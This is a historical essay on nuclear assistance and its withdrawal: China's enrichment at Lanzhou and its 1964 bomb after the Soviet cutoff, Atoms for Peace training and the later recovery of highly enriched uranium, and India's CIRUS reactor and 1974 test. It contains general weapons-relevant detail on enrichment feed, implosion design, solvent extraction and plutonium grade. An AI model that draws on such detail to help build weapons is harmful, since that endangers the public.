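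Without the uranium hexafluoride the Soviets had promised, China had to make its own to supply the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. It was building a large hexafluoride factory at Jiuquan, but that would take years, so the Institute of Atomic Energy set up a makeshift one near Beijing. Zhang describes its equipment as two simple stoves, each two metres high and less than half a metre across. A test line yielded 3.4 kg in October 1960. By October 1963 the stoves had produced 18.5 tons, which became Lanzhou's first feed. The Jiuquan factory did not send its first batch until February 1964.

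Those 18.5 tons contained about 12.5 tons of natural uranium. If the plant's waste still held 0.3 to 0.4% uranium-235, the range Zhang uses in his estimates for Lanzhou, the feed was enough, by a rough calculation, for about 43 to 57 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, less whatever stayed inside the machines. That is roughly one and a half to two times the amount the IAEA now uses to plan its inspections.

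Uranium hexafluoride becomes corrosive when it meets water, so the whole plant had to be airtight. Lanzhou had kilometres of pipe and more than 10,000 joints. Its engineers replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks. They then had to treat the inside of the machines with fluorine compounds before letting in the hexafluoride. Filling the machines too fast could burn the porous barriers that separated the uranium isotopes. According to the official history, the crews treated several thousand pieces of equipment without damaging a single barrier. If Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng are right that Moscow never shared the barrier technology, China would have struggled to replace any that burned.

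The crews tested ten machines of different models at the end of 1961 and finished installing the rest in November 1962. By then the ministry wanted a bomb test in 1964, and the start-up plan that came with the Soviet design was too slow. Chinese theorists recalculated it, dividing the machines into nine groups and working out how to draw weapons-grade uranium once five groups were running, half a year earlier than the original plan allowed. The first group started in April 1963 and the fifth in December. The theorists calculated that the product would reach 90% on 14 January 1964, and at 11:05 that morning the operators opened the valves and collected it.

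According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*, American intelligence analysts at first assumed that China's test had used plutonium. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb had used uranium, and the analysts realised that Lanzhou had started work sooner than they had thought.

### Designing the bomb

The weapons institute in Beijing had existed mainly to receive and study the Soviet model and documents. After the letter it had to work out a design itself, and it began in early 1960. According to the official history, its researchers started from published books, foreign papers and data that Moscow had supplied for building the weapons laboratory in Qinghai province. This account of their sources leaves out the Soviet lectures of 1958, an omission that suited a story of self-reliance.

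The researchers chose an implosion bomb over a gun-type bomb. A gun-type bomb brings pieces of uranium together to form a critical mass. An implosion bomb squeezes its uranium with a surrounding layer of explosive, which takes less uranium but needs a shock wave of exactly the right shape. At first the researchers had only manual and electric calculators, and they worked in shifts day and night for several months to calculate how the wave would move through the material. The theoretical design was ready by about the end of 1962.

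In September 1962 the ministry proposed a test within two years, and the government approved the plan that December. Engineers tested a small-scale version of the device without a nuclear explosion in November 1963. The workshop at Jiuquan made the first uranium core in May 1964, and on 6 June engineers tested a full-size version with everything except the nuclear material. Technicians finished assembling the device on 19 August, and it exploded at the Xinjiang test site on 16 October 1964.

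The design and the uranium were ready within months of each other, so the model in the railcars probably would not have brought the test forward much. Even with a perfect blueprint in 1959, China would have had no weapons-grade uranium until Lanzhou was running. The missing components, the hexafluoride, and the specialists' experience probably mattered more, and Moscow withdrew those in 1960.

### Whether China needed the aid

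On 3 October 1964, thirteen days before the test, Khrushchev told a Japanese parliamentary delegation that China could explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had supplied the technology and taught the Chinese how to build one. In the version Ichikawa quotes, he added that Chinese scientists had been able to watch secret Soviet work. Khrushchev fell from power on 14 October. China exploded its bomb two days later, and Zhou compared the explosion to a farewell firework for him.

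Shen and Xia largely agree with Khrushchev. They conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six Soviet agreements, and that no other country would have given it such help. They do not say that China would never have succeeded alone.

Liu and Liu rate the aid lower. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an essay that relies on their 2009 article, reports their finding that Moscow often delivered less than it had promised. It also reports their judgement that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet experts left. The essay concludes from this that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid, which does not follow. Moscow could have broken many promises and still delivered the plant that made the bomb possible, and the experts' help may be why the programme was on course when they left. The essay also dates their departure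 to June 1959, when they were still at work, so it is unclear which date Liu and Liu's judgement refers to.

Comparing the plutonium and uranium routes gives a rough idea of how much the Soviet aid helped. The reactor at Jiuquan was little more than a concrete base when the Soviet experts left. It did not start until October 1966, and a pilot plant for separating plutonium followed in 1968. China had weapons-grade uranium in January 1964 from the Lanzhou plant, for which the Soviet Union had supplied the design and most of the machines. The gap of about four years between the uranium and the pilot plant overstates the effect of the aid, because the ministry halted work on the reactor to finish Lanzhou. But if Lanzhou had been only a concrete base in 1960, a test in 1964 would have been very unlikely.

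### How long the delay was

Shen and Xia do not put a number on the delay, but the forecasts of the time offer some clues.

| When | Forecast or target | Time it actually took |
|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | Mao: atomic and hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles in ten years | Atomic bomb, 6 years 4 months; hydrogen bomb, 9 years |
| June 1959 | Soviet experts: at least two years to fissile material | 4 years 7 months |
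| July 1959 | Zhou: eight years to develop the bomb | 5 years 3 months |
| After the recall | Foreign observers: no Chinese bomb for 20 years | About 4 years |
| September 1962 | Nuclear ministry: a test within two years | 2 years 1 month |

China beat Zhou's target by almost three years, but that does not show that the cutoff was harmless. Zhou set the target after the letter, when he had reason to be cautious, and his ministry wanted both a first test and a stock of bombs by then. Mao's ten-year figure is also a poor measure of what China could have done with Soviet help, because he was encouraging his generals and the figure covered missiles and hydrogen bombs as well.

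The Soviet estimate is more useful because it came from engineers working on the plants and assumed that their help would continue. If they were right that China needed at least two years, China could not have had fissile material before the middle of 1961. It got some in January 1964, so the cutoff would have delayed it by at most about two and a half years. The delay could have been much shorter, because "at least two years" might have meant three or four.

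The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise at speed, would have slowed the programme even if the Soviet experts had stayed. At the weapons laboratory in Qinghai, 1,500 officials and workers had to farm, hunt and fish to feed the rest. The cutoff may also have saved some time by pushing the ministry to drop other projects and concentrate on Lanzhou. The length of the delay caused by the cutoff remains unknown, because no source can show how a programme with Soviet help would have fared in the same famine.

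### Resolve and leverage

China named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. Zhang (2024) writes in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that the name commemorated the letter. Shen and Xia cite the name when they argue that the Soviet refusal angered China's leaders and made them determined to develop nuclear weapons on their own.

The name shows that the letter angered them. It is weaker evidence that they wanted the bomb more than before, since Mao had told his colleagues in 1955 that China would succeed with or without Soviet help. According to The China Project, China had also been building a parallel programme in case the aid stopped. The cutoff clearly changed how China pursued the bomb. Self-reliance became official policy, and the best scientists moved to the weapons institute.

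China also expanded its plans to include a hydrogen bomb. By Zhang's account, Liu Jie, who later succeeded Song as minister, realised from a Soviet expert's evasive answers that Moscow would never share it. In December 1960, four months after the recall, a separate group began studying the hydrogen bomb so that the atomic bomb team would not be distracted. The designers later tried a Soviet scheme with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, but it proved a dead end. How the scheme reached them is still unknown. China tested a hydrogen device of its own design on 28 December 1966.

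The break also gave China a new reason to build more plants. Soviet engineers knew exactly where its nuclear sites were. According to the Nuclear Museum, Beijing feared an attack on the sites and ordered a new, secret weapons-design centre at Zitong. From 1964 the government also planned a second set of plants for bomb material in the mountainous interior, because it was worried about both the Soviet Union and the United States.

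Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, called the refusal to send the model a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left the Soviet Union without leverage. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* offers some support for the claim about leverage. In December 1957, two months after the accord, China publicly backed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests. In October 1960, two months after the last experts left, its foreign ministry told Chinese embassies that China could not agree to Khrushchev's plan for complete disarmament. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* counts the refusal to help China become a nuclear power among the most important causes of the wider Sino-Soviet conflict.

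Brezhnev was right about the timing, but he probably overrated Moscow's leverage. While China was still expecting the model bomb, Mao shelled Jinmen without warning Moscow, and Beijing ignored the Soviet request to support a test ban. Moscow's remaining influence in 1960 came from goods it had not yet delivered, above all the hexafluoride and the missing parts for Lanzhou. It could have traded these for concessions or threatened to withhold them. After Moscow cut them off, China learned to make them itself.

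## Atoms for Peace: fuel that could be recalled and training that could not

When Moscow ended its aid to China, it had to rely on departing engineers to carry blueprints home. In the same years, the United States was spreading civil nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace. It planned from the start to recover the fuel, which it leased to other countries and required them to return after use. It had no such plan for the knowledge it published, taught and gave away.

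### From a speech to 43 agreements

President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. Material given to the agency could not go into bombs, so he hoped the plan would also slow the arms race. The Soviet Union did not take up that part of the proposal, and the agency, now the IAEA, had no statute until October 1956.

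A 1946 American law had blocked most nuclear cooperation with other countries, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed it again under bilateral agreements. Time's *The Atom* reported early negotiations with Britain, Canada, Belgium and Italy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the American weapons plants and civil nuclear research, managed the programme with the State Department. In a secret progress report, the State Department and AEC (1957) counted 43 agreements negotiated by February 1957. Research-reactor agreements covered 33 countries, and power-reactor agreements covered eight. Twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors from six American manufacturers.

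The United States also helped pay for foreign nuclear programs. GAO's *U.S. financial assistance in the development of foreign nuclear energy programs*, a 1975 report by Congress's audit office, found agreements in effect with 29 countries, the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. It reported that 26 countries received about $9 million in grants for research reactors between 1953 and 1962, with each grant limited to half the cost of a reactor or $350,000, whichever was less. The average grant was almost $350,000, so nearly every recipient must have received the maximum. A history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds that another 19 nations received grants for equipment, and that American national laboratories set up "sister" laboratories in Turkey, Thailand, South Korea and Colombia.

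Speed mattered because the aims were largely political. The State Department and AEC wanted to keep the American lead, draw allies and uncommitted countries closer, and leave the Soviet Union little room to compete. In their report, they called the first phase of the programme "political rather than technical".

### Fuel on a lease

Under a lease, the supplier still owns the fuel. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004) describes the early terms, which required the recipient to send used fuel back to the United States for treatment and disposal. This kept the recipient from acquiring the plutonium in the used fuel and gave it no reason to build a reprocessing plant.

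The State Department and AEC set out other rules that supported the lease. Exported fuel could contain at most 20% uranium-235, except for gram quantities for research and limited amounts for materials-testing reactors. Used fuel would normally go for reprocessing to American plants or to plants under an international arrangement that Washington accepted. The United States also offered $12 a gram for any plutonium that formed in its fuel and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. At that price, a country would have earned $96,000 for 8 kg of plutonium, the amount around which the IAEA now plans its inspections.

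By early 1957 the United States had barely begun to apply these controls. It had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any one country, and it had inspected nothing. The policy's stated aim was to prevent the diversion of material that America supplied, but officials now thought it at least as important to control the plutonium that other countries would make with American equipment. They doubted that every country would accept inspection, and India seemed determined to avoid it. India later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in CIRUS, a reactor supplied by Canada.

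The United States changed the fuel lease arrangement in 1964 and was soon exporting highly enriched uranium in bulk. *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, which summarises a 2014 review for Congress, puts the total at about 22,600 kg, with a peak in the late 1960s. The programme had abandoned the 20% enrichment limit, its best protection against misuse of fresh fuel, within about ten years.

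### What the programme taught

In August 1955 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States had proposed the meeting and declassified a large amount of technical work for it. The State Department and AEC considered the conference the programme's greatest concrete achievement up to then.

Some of the American papers at Geneva described solvent extraction, a method of reprocessing used fuel. A plant dissolves the fuel in acid and mixes the solution with an organic liquid, which absorbs the uranium and plutonium and leaves most of the radioactive waste behind. Further steps separate the plutonium from the uranium. American weapons plants had developed this chemistry, but civil reactor operators could also use it to recover unburned fuel.

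A second round of declassification followed in December 1956, when the United States, Britain and Canada revised their joint secrecy rules. The AEC planned to release everything essential to the design, construction and operation of civilian power reactors by April 1957. Officials welcomed the change because they would no longer have to negotiate security arrangements with each partner. They were also planning a symposium in Brussels on chemical reprocessing. The United States was therefore trying to keep reprocessing in its own plants while its experts taught other countries how to do it.

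The AEC gave technical libraries to other governments, and by mid-1958 it had approved them for 54 countries. By early 1957 foreign representatives had made 1,224 unclassified visits to AEC sites, and American missions with more than 300 members had visited 56 countries.

Engineers could learn the subject more thoroughly at the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering, which the AEC opened at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago on 14 March 1955. The first class had 40 students from 20 countries and graduated that October. Argonne National Laboratory's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) lists the subjects:

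- the design, construction and operation of research reactors
- the principles of power-reactor design
- the chemistry and metallurgy of reactor materials
- the handling of irradiated materials

All of it was unclassified. The school also had a small training reactor, Argonaut, which students could operate themselves, according to Argonne National Laboratory. They could therefore pick up some of the tacit knowledge that a donated library does not contain.

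The AEC's paper for the second Geneva conference in 1958, *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*, counts about 300 foreign participants from 43 countries at Argonne through 1957. About the same number had taken a four-week course at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on how to use radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that doctors and researchers work with. A centre in Puerto Rico taught in Spanish. The Argonne school had trained 800 people, some of them American, by the time it closed in 1965.

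The 800 graduates were spread over some 40 countries, or about 20 per country, far fewer than the 300 to 500 specialists Zhou Enlai had wanted for China. A typical country could staff a research reactor with its Argonne graduates but could not have built a weapons industry with them alone. It could also have them teach others, and the United States would have no say in whom they taught.

### What officials said about the weapons risk

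American officials first focused on the danger posed by the material. A State Department planning paper on how a shared stockpile might work concluded that research and medicine would use too little fissile material to pose a serious military risk, but that power stations would be somewhat more dangerous because they would spread substantial amounts around the world.

In October 1955 Bernard Baruch, who had presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, complained to the secretary of state that the control of peaceful uses seemed to have dropped out of sight. The same week Harold Knapp, an AEC analyst, showed a draft paper on the subject to Farley, a State Department official. Farley's memorandum, *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), records Knapp's argument that the main threat would come from the spread of power reactors and plutonium separation,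 not from the material the United States might send abroad.

Knapp wrote that any reasonably advanced industrial country could now learn from the open literature how to build a plant that separated about 20 kg of plutonium a year. He estimated that the plant would cost about half a million dollars and that a natural-uranium reactor to feed it would cost $10 million to $15 million. Neither needed enriched uranium, so leasing American fuel would not have given Washington any control over either. Knapp named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina among many countries for which a weapons capability was "not remote".

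Knapp's figures probably overestimated what a country could do with published papers. Even with Soviet help at the start, China had no pilot plant for separating plutonium until 1968, although it had put uranium first. But his main point was sound. Two months after Geneva, an analyst inside the AEC had concluded that the programme was giving away what mattered most for a bomb. The AEC went ahead with the second declassification a year later.

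The United States had some reason to share its nuclear research. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission noted in 1957 that India, Japan, France and Germany showed some interest in nuclear supplies that the United States would not control. Withholding American papers might have delayed such countries without stopping them, and Washington would have lost the influence it wanted. Historians and arms control experts still disagree about whether the programme accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* recounts.

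### The recall from Dalat

South Vietnam had an American-supplied research reactor at Dalat, in the central highlands, where staff made radioisotopes for research and medicine. The United States transferred plutonium and other radioactive material to the South Vietnamese government in 1962. In the spring of 1975, with communist forces about to win the war, the director of the reactor went to the American embassy in Saigon and reminded officials of the radioactive material he was storing.

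The Las Vegas Sun's *DOE reveals Vietnam plutonium mistake* (1997) reports that two American scientists, Wally Hendrickson and John Horan, then volunteered to fetch the material. The ambassador told them that if Dalat fell they should walk 50 miles through the jungle to the coast. They flew in on Easter Sunday, 30 March, on a cargo plane with special handling equipment, and worked for two days with almost no sleep. Someone shot at Horan one night. They left on a plane full of refugees a few hours before the town fell.

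The BBC World Service's *Vietnam War* says that Hendrickson's task was to remove the reactor's fuel rods, and that the United States had discussed bombing the reactor as a last resort. It also calls the reactor a source of weapons-grade fuel, which is hard to reconcile with the AEC's 20% limit on most exported fuel. If that limit applied at Dalat, the rods were far from weapons-grade, and removing them mainly denied the new government a working reactor.

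The mission also brought out a canister that Hendrickson believed held 80 grams of plutonium. It went into storage at Hanford, an American nuclear site, where an official discovered in 1979 that the canister held the decayed remains of polonium. Someone had mislabelled it, and the plutonium was still in Vietnam. The US government kept the mistake secret until 1997, when investigators thought they had located the plutonium at Dalat. Eighty grams is far too little for a bomb, but the Americans took four years to notice the error even though they had packed the material themselves with the director's cooperation.

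The building and much of the equipment stayed, and another supplier could provide fuel. The American recall kept the reactor idle for years, until Soviet engineers rebuilt it and restarted it in the early 1980s. World Nuclear News' *Vietnam returns HEU fuel, Czech Republic to follow suit* (2007) describes a Russian design with an output of 500 kilowatts and fuel enriched to 36%. The Soviet fuel was closer to weapons grade than the American fuel had been, and under the AEC's 20% rule it would not have qualified for an ordinary research reactor.

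It is unclear how many of the reactor's trained staff left Vietnam in 1975. The Sun's account follows the two Americans and the canister. Some of the staff may have been among the refugees, since anyone in the south who had worked closely with the Americans had reason to leave. A country can lose know-how when its experts emigrate.

The reactor later had capable staff. According to an account of American talks at Dalat published by Scoop, the institute there agreed in 2004 to work with Argonne on calculations for rearranging the reactor's core and to send two scientists to the laboratory. But the Soviet engineers who rebuilt the reactor would also have trained people, so this does not show that the American training of the 1960s had survived.

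The Dalat scientists were planning for fuel enriched to less than 20%. In 2007 Vietnam finished converting the reactor and, with American help, sent about 4.5 kg of unused, highly enriched Soviet-type fuel to Russia. The United States had removed its own fuel from Dalat in 1975 to keep it from North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

### Bringing highly enriched uranium home

Dalat's conversion was part of a much larger effort. A reactor that switches to lower-enriched fuel still needs about as much uranium-235 in its core, so engineers have to pack far more uranium into each fuel element. The United States began developing these denser fuels in the late 1970s. Once a reactor has converted or closed, its operators no longer need the highly enriched uranium and can send it away.

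In 1996 the Department of Energy announced in its *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Fact Sheet* that the United States would take back used fuel from foreign research reactors, aiming to eventually end civil trade in highly enriched uranium. Rich countries paid a fee. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) found that the programme covered 34 countries and that 11 had sent back all their American-supplied highly enriched uranium. A second programme helped 14 countries return Russian-origin uranium to Russia. By 2015 it had moved more than 2,200 kg, enough for nearly 100 weapons, according to VOA's *Successful U.S.- Uzbek Partnership on HEU*, an American government editorial.

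The United States had trouble establishing how much of its own uranium there was to recover. GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* reported in 1982 that the government had exported more than 16,000 kg for research reactors in over 40 nations, and that its central tracking system was incomplete and inaccurate. When Congress asked a decade later where the material was, officials could verify the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7%, according to GAO's 2011 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The rest was not necessarily missing, since reactors had burned some of it and other fuel had already been returned, but for decades the United States could not have drawn up a full list of what to recall.

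The number of countries free of highly enriched uranium rose from 28 in 2015 to 33 in 2020, not counting Taiwan, which is also free of it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Materials* gives 34 for 2024. By September 2025 the American conversion programme had converted 111 reactors and isotope plants or confirmed that they had shut, according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027.

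Venezuela, one of the programme's earliest customers, is the most recent country to give up its fuel. The 1957 list of American reactor sales includes one near Caracas. Venezuela's only reactor, RV-1, ended its research work in 1991, but its surplus fuel stayed where it was for another 35 years. In spring 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that recovers such material, removed 13.5 kg of uranium enriched above 20% and shipped it to South Carolina. The long delay was evidently not due to the work itself, since NNSA (2026) reports that its team finished less than six weeks after first visiting the site. The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela* (2026) connects the removal to improved relations after an American military operation there, and notes that Britain had supplied some of the fuel.

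The Venezuelan fuel weighed about half the IAEA's planning amount of 25 kg, and only part of it was uranium-235. Worldwide, however, NNSA and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996. By the rule of thumb in the VOA editorial, that is enough for more than 300 weapons. Thieves can no longer steal that material from a university reactor, and later governments of the countries that held it can no longer seize it.

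### What the returns left in place

At the start of 2025, states without nuclear weapons still held about 4 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium, all under safeguards, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Including nuclear-armed states, 22 countries had at least 1 kg in civilian stocks in 2024. Many of the research reactors that still use this fuel are hard to convert to low-enriched uranium. In 2020, 72 research reactors still ran on highly enriched uranium, often for scientific reasons, according to IAEA figures in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. Russia had more than 40% of such reactors in 2016, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

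The returns are also becoming smaller. For 2027, the Department of Energy plans to remove or confirm the disposal of 15 kg abroad. It will send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute that country's remaining stock there, because some material is hard to move to a repository elsewhere. The budget would raise spending on removal by 83% and cut spending on reactor conversion and uranium supply by 18%.

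The uranium stock is also smaller than the plutonium stock. IPFM estimates that states without nuclear weapons own about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, including Japan's 44.4 tonnes. This plutonium is under safeguards too, but its owners want to use it as fuel and have not offered to give it up.

Governments that returned uranium often kept their reactors. Vietnam agreed to ship out its fresh fuel after receiving assurance that this would not interrupt its reactor's work. The Department of Energy offers replacement fuel or other incentives to owners of surplus material and helps countries dismantle sensitive equipment when a reactor closes. A government that accepts replacement fuel gives up material it could have used in a weapon, but its engineers keep running the reactor and training their successors.

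The United States never tried to reverse the training. It resumed international courses at Argonne in 1976, now with the IAEA, and between 1980 and 1996 the laboratory taught more than 2,100 people from around the world. The organizers chose subjects more cautiously than before, including radiation protection, nuclear safety and energy planning.

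## India: the CIRUS reactor and the 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it said it had kept the promise because the explosion was peaceful. Canada and the United States disagreed, and over the next few years they cut off most of their nuclear help.

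### What each supplier gave

The physicist Homi Bhabha ran India's atomic energy programme until his death in 1966. He wanted a heavy-water reactor, and Canada, which had developed one during the Second World War, was looking for customers. The two governments came to terms under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Commonwealth countries (Sarkar, *Ploughshares and Swords*, 2022). Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, India would provide the site, labour and local materials. Canada would pay the external costs of design and manufacture, train Indian staff, and send experts to help build the reactor and run it at first (Nonpro Archive, *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). The reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as aid, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*. It first sustained a chain reaction in July 1960 and had a thermal output of 40 megawatts.

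The United States supplied the heavy water for CIRUS. A reactor loses a little heavy water each year but does not use it up like fuel, so most of the American contribution was complete once the water arrived. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel rods itself.

India also needed a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium. Indian engineers could learn the chemistry from papers the United States had declassified for the 1955 Geneva conference, where Bhabha presided, and they could learn reactor engineering at courses such as Argonne's. Bhabha also bought designs, signing a contract in 1959 with Vitro International, whose parent company had recently designed a plutonium separation plant for the American weapons site at Hanford. Sarkar notes that the sale was legal and caused no controversy at the time.

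Indian engineers finished their plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in February 1964. Bhabha said that Indians had designed and built it entirely by themselves, but they had started from American designs by Vitro. They adapted those designs as they built the plant, and so learned much more than they would have from receiving a finished one.

### Promises without inspectors

Canada's agreement limited CIRUS to peaceful purposes. The American contract allowed India to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a cable from the American embassy in New Delhi, quoted those words on the day of the test. Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or gave the supplier a reliable way to check what India did with the plutonium.

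One reason was that the Canadian agreement came before the IAEA had any safeguards (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Another was that Bhabha opposed them. When governments negotiated the agency's statute, he objected that countries seeking aid would face "an infinite chain of control" while others faced none. He had also told the Geneva conference that nuclear power would give many nations material from which a bomb was "but a relatively small step". He took this to mean that safeguards could not work forever, though a supplier could equally have taken it as a reason to insist on them.

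The few controls on CIRUS soon lapsed. Canada's safeguards covered the fuel it had supplied, and by mid-1964 India had replaced that fuel with its own. Bhabha then argued that the fuel was free of safeguards. He said that the United States had sold the heavy water "outright without controls", and the Trombay plant fell outside any agreement because India had built it.

The safeguards depended on where the fuel came from, so it matters who made the first load. According to Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada made half and the United States made the other half. But the 1956 agreement named only Canada and India as possible suppliers, so the attribution to the United States is probably a mistake.

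### From uranium rods to a nuclear device

The plutonium began as uranium-238 in CIRUS's fuel rods. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so at full power CIRUS could make about 40 grams a day, or 12 kg in a year of 300 operating days. Canadian experts also told American diplomats that it could make up to 12 kg a year, according to documents that Firstpost describes. That is one and a half times the IAEA's planning amount of 8 kg. China's Soviet-supplied reactor would have needed more than four years to make 8 kg.

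Weapon designers want plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor for too long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Operators who want weapon-grade plutonium therefore remove the fuel early. In 1964 State Department analysts noticed that India was changing the core of CIRUS unusually often, every six months. They accepted that research and training might explain this, but could see no immediate civilian need for the plutonium. In 1968 the Canadian experts told American diplomats that some fuel had been in the reactor for a short enough time to yield weapon-grade plutonium.

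In May 1964 the Trombay plant began separating plutonium from the used fuel by solvent extraction. Bhabha had given a civilian reason for this work in his 1958 three-stage plan for nuclear power. Reactors burning natural uranium would produce plutonium, breeder reactors would use it as fuel while making more, and later reactors would run on thorium, which India has in abundance. The plan required a plutonium stockpile whether or not anyone in India wanted a bomb.

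The scientists still had to learn how plutonium behaves in a fast chain reaction. They built PURNIMA, a small plutonium-fueled reactor, based on the design of a Soviet reactor at Dubna. P. K. Iyengar, a physicist on the explosives project, later said that PURNIMA had helped them check their calculations for a plutonium chain reaction. The Soviet Union had thus also contributed to the device, apparently without intending to.

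China's first test in 1964 started a public debate in India about whether to build a bomb, and a group at Trombay had studied nuclear explosions ever since. The historian George Perkovich, cited in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), conjectures that support in principle was firm by late 1971, that concentrated work on the components began in spring 1972, and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. The team had about 75 scientists and engineers, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*.

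The Indian team designed an implosion device with a plutonium core, in which a small source of polonium and beryllium releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. That source was not ready until early May 1974. Army engineers struck water in their first shaft and had to dig another. They had told nearby villagers that the government was looking for oil. At 8:05 a.m. on 18 May, the team set off the device about 100 metres underground. India gave the yield as 12 kilotons, while other estimates are as low as 8 kilotons.

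### Was it a peaceful explosion?

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term the United States had done much to establish. American scientists had been studying the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals and free oil and gas since the 1950s, and in 1967 the AEC had exploded a 29-kiloton device in New Mexico to release natural gas. The Soviet Union had a similar programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which India had refused to sign, provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. India argued that a technique the superpowers used for peaceful ends could not become military when India used it. Its ambassador in Washington, T. N. Kaul, added that India had broken no agreement and had used only its own technology, material and people. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the use of plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor Canada had supplied.

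The United States had replied in 1970, when the AEC told India in a formal note that using CIRUS plutonium in an explosive, whatever the purpose, would not count as peaceful use under the heavy-water contract. Washington reasoned that nobody could distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon. An Indian negotiator had already accepted that the technology was the same but maintained that a weapon has features a peaceful device lacks. India never answered the note.

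Canada gave a similar warning. Around 1970, Canadian officials noticed that India had stopped publishing statistics on its plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told India that it should not use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. Both suppliers had stated their positions before Gandhi approved the test, but these were their own interpretations of contracts that India had signed in the 1950s, and neither contract named anyone who could settle the disagreement.

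The vague wording also made it harder to respond to a test. In March 1972 David Schneider, then head of the India desk in Washington, told a Canadian diplomat that any punishment would depend on whether a test "violated existing agreements", according to a cable from the State Department (1972). When India tested two years later, Schneider was running the embassy in New Delhi. He cabled that if the plutonium came from CIRUS, the United States had "a problem" with the Indian government, which rejected the American reading.

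Secretary of State Henry Kissinger weakened the American case further by telling Indian diplomats that an advanced country could control a peaceful explosion precisely but a beginner could not. This implied that peaceful explosions were possible. The Carnegie Endowment reports that India now admits it tested a weapon design.

### What the suppliers cut off

By 1974 the suppliers had little left to withhold from the part of the programme that had made the device.

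| What India had | Main foreign supplier | What a cutoff could still do |
|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | Canada | Very little, because India made the fuel |
| Heavy water in CIRUS | United States | Little, because India already had it |
| Trombay reprocessing plant | United States (designs) | Nothing, because it was running |
| Second Rajasthan power reactor | Canada | Delay completion |
| Two Tarapur power reactors | United States | Stop the fuel |

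Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation at once. The suspension mainly affected two Canadian-designed CANDU power reactors in Rajasthan, the first of which Canada had agreed to supply in 1963. A Canadian minister later pointed out, in a debate published by openparliament.ca, that India had not made its first device with CANDU technology. The cutoff therefore harmed India's electricity programme much more than its explosives programme.

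Canada and India began talks in March 1975 on resuming help in Rajasthan, and a year later their negotiators initialled an agreement. But in May 1976 Canada ended the cooperation. The Indian foreign secretary, J. S. Mehta, called this a "breach of faith", since India had been willing to accept stronger safeguards on the Rajasthan project than its existing agreement required. He blamed criticism of Trudeau at home and Canada's obligations to other suppliers. The Canadian press also objected to dealing with India while Gandhi was ruling by emergency decree. By ending the cooperation, Canada lost the stronger safeguards it had just negotiated.

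At first, Kissinger told American embassies to keep their comments on the test low-key. Congress took a harder line after it learned that American heavy water had helped make the plutonium. Paul Leventhal, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005) that without this discovery there would have been no Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978, required countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of American nuclear supply. These safeguards cover every nuclear plant and all nuclear material in a country.

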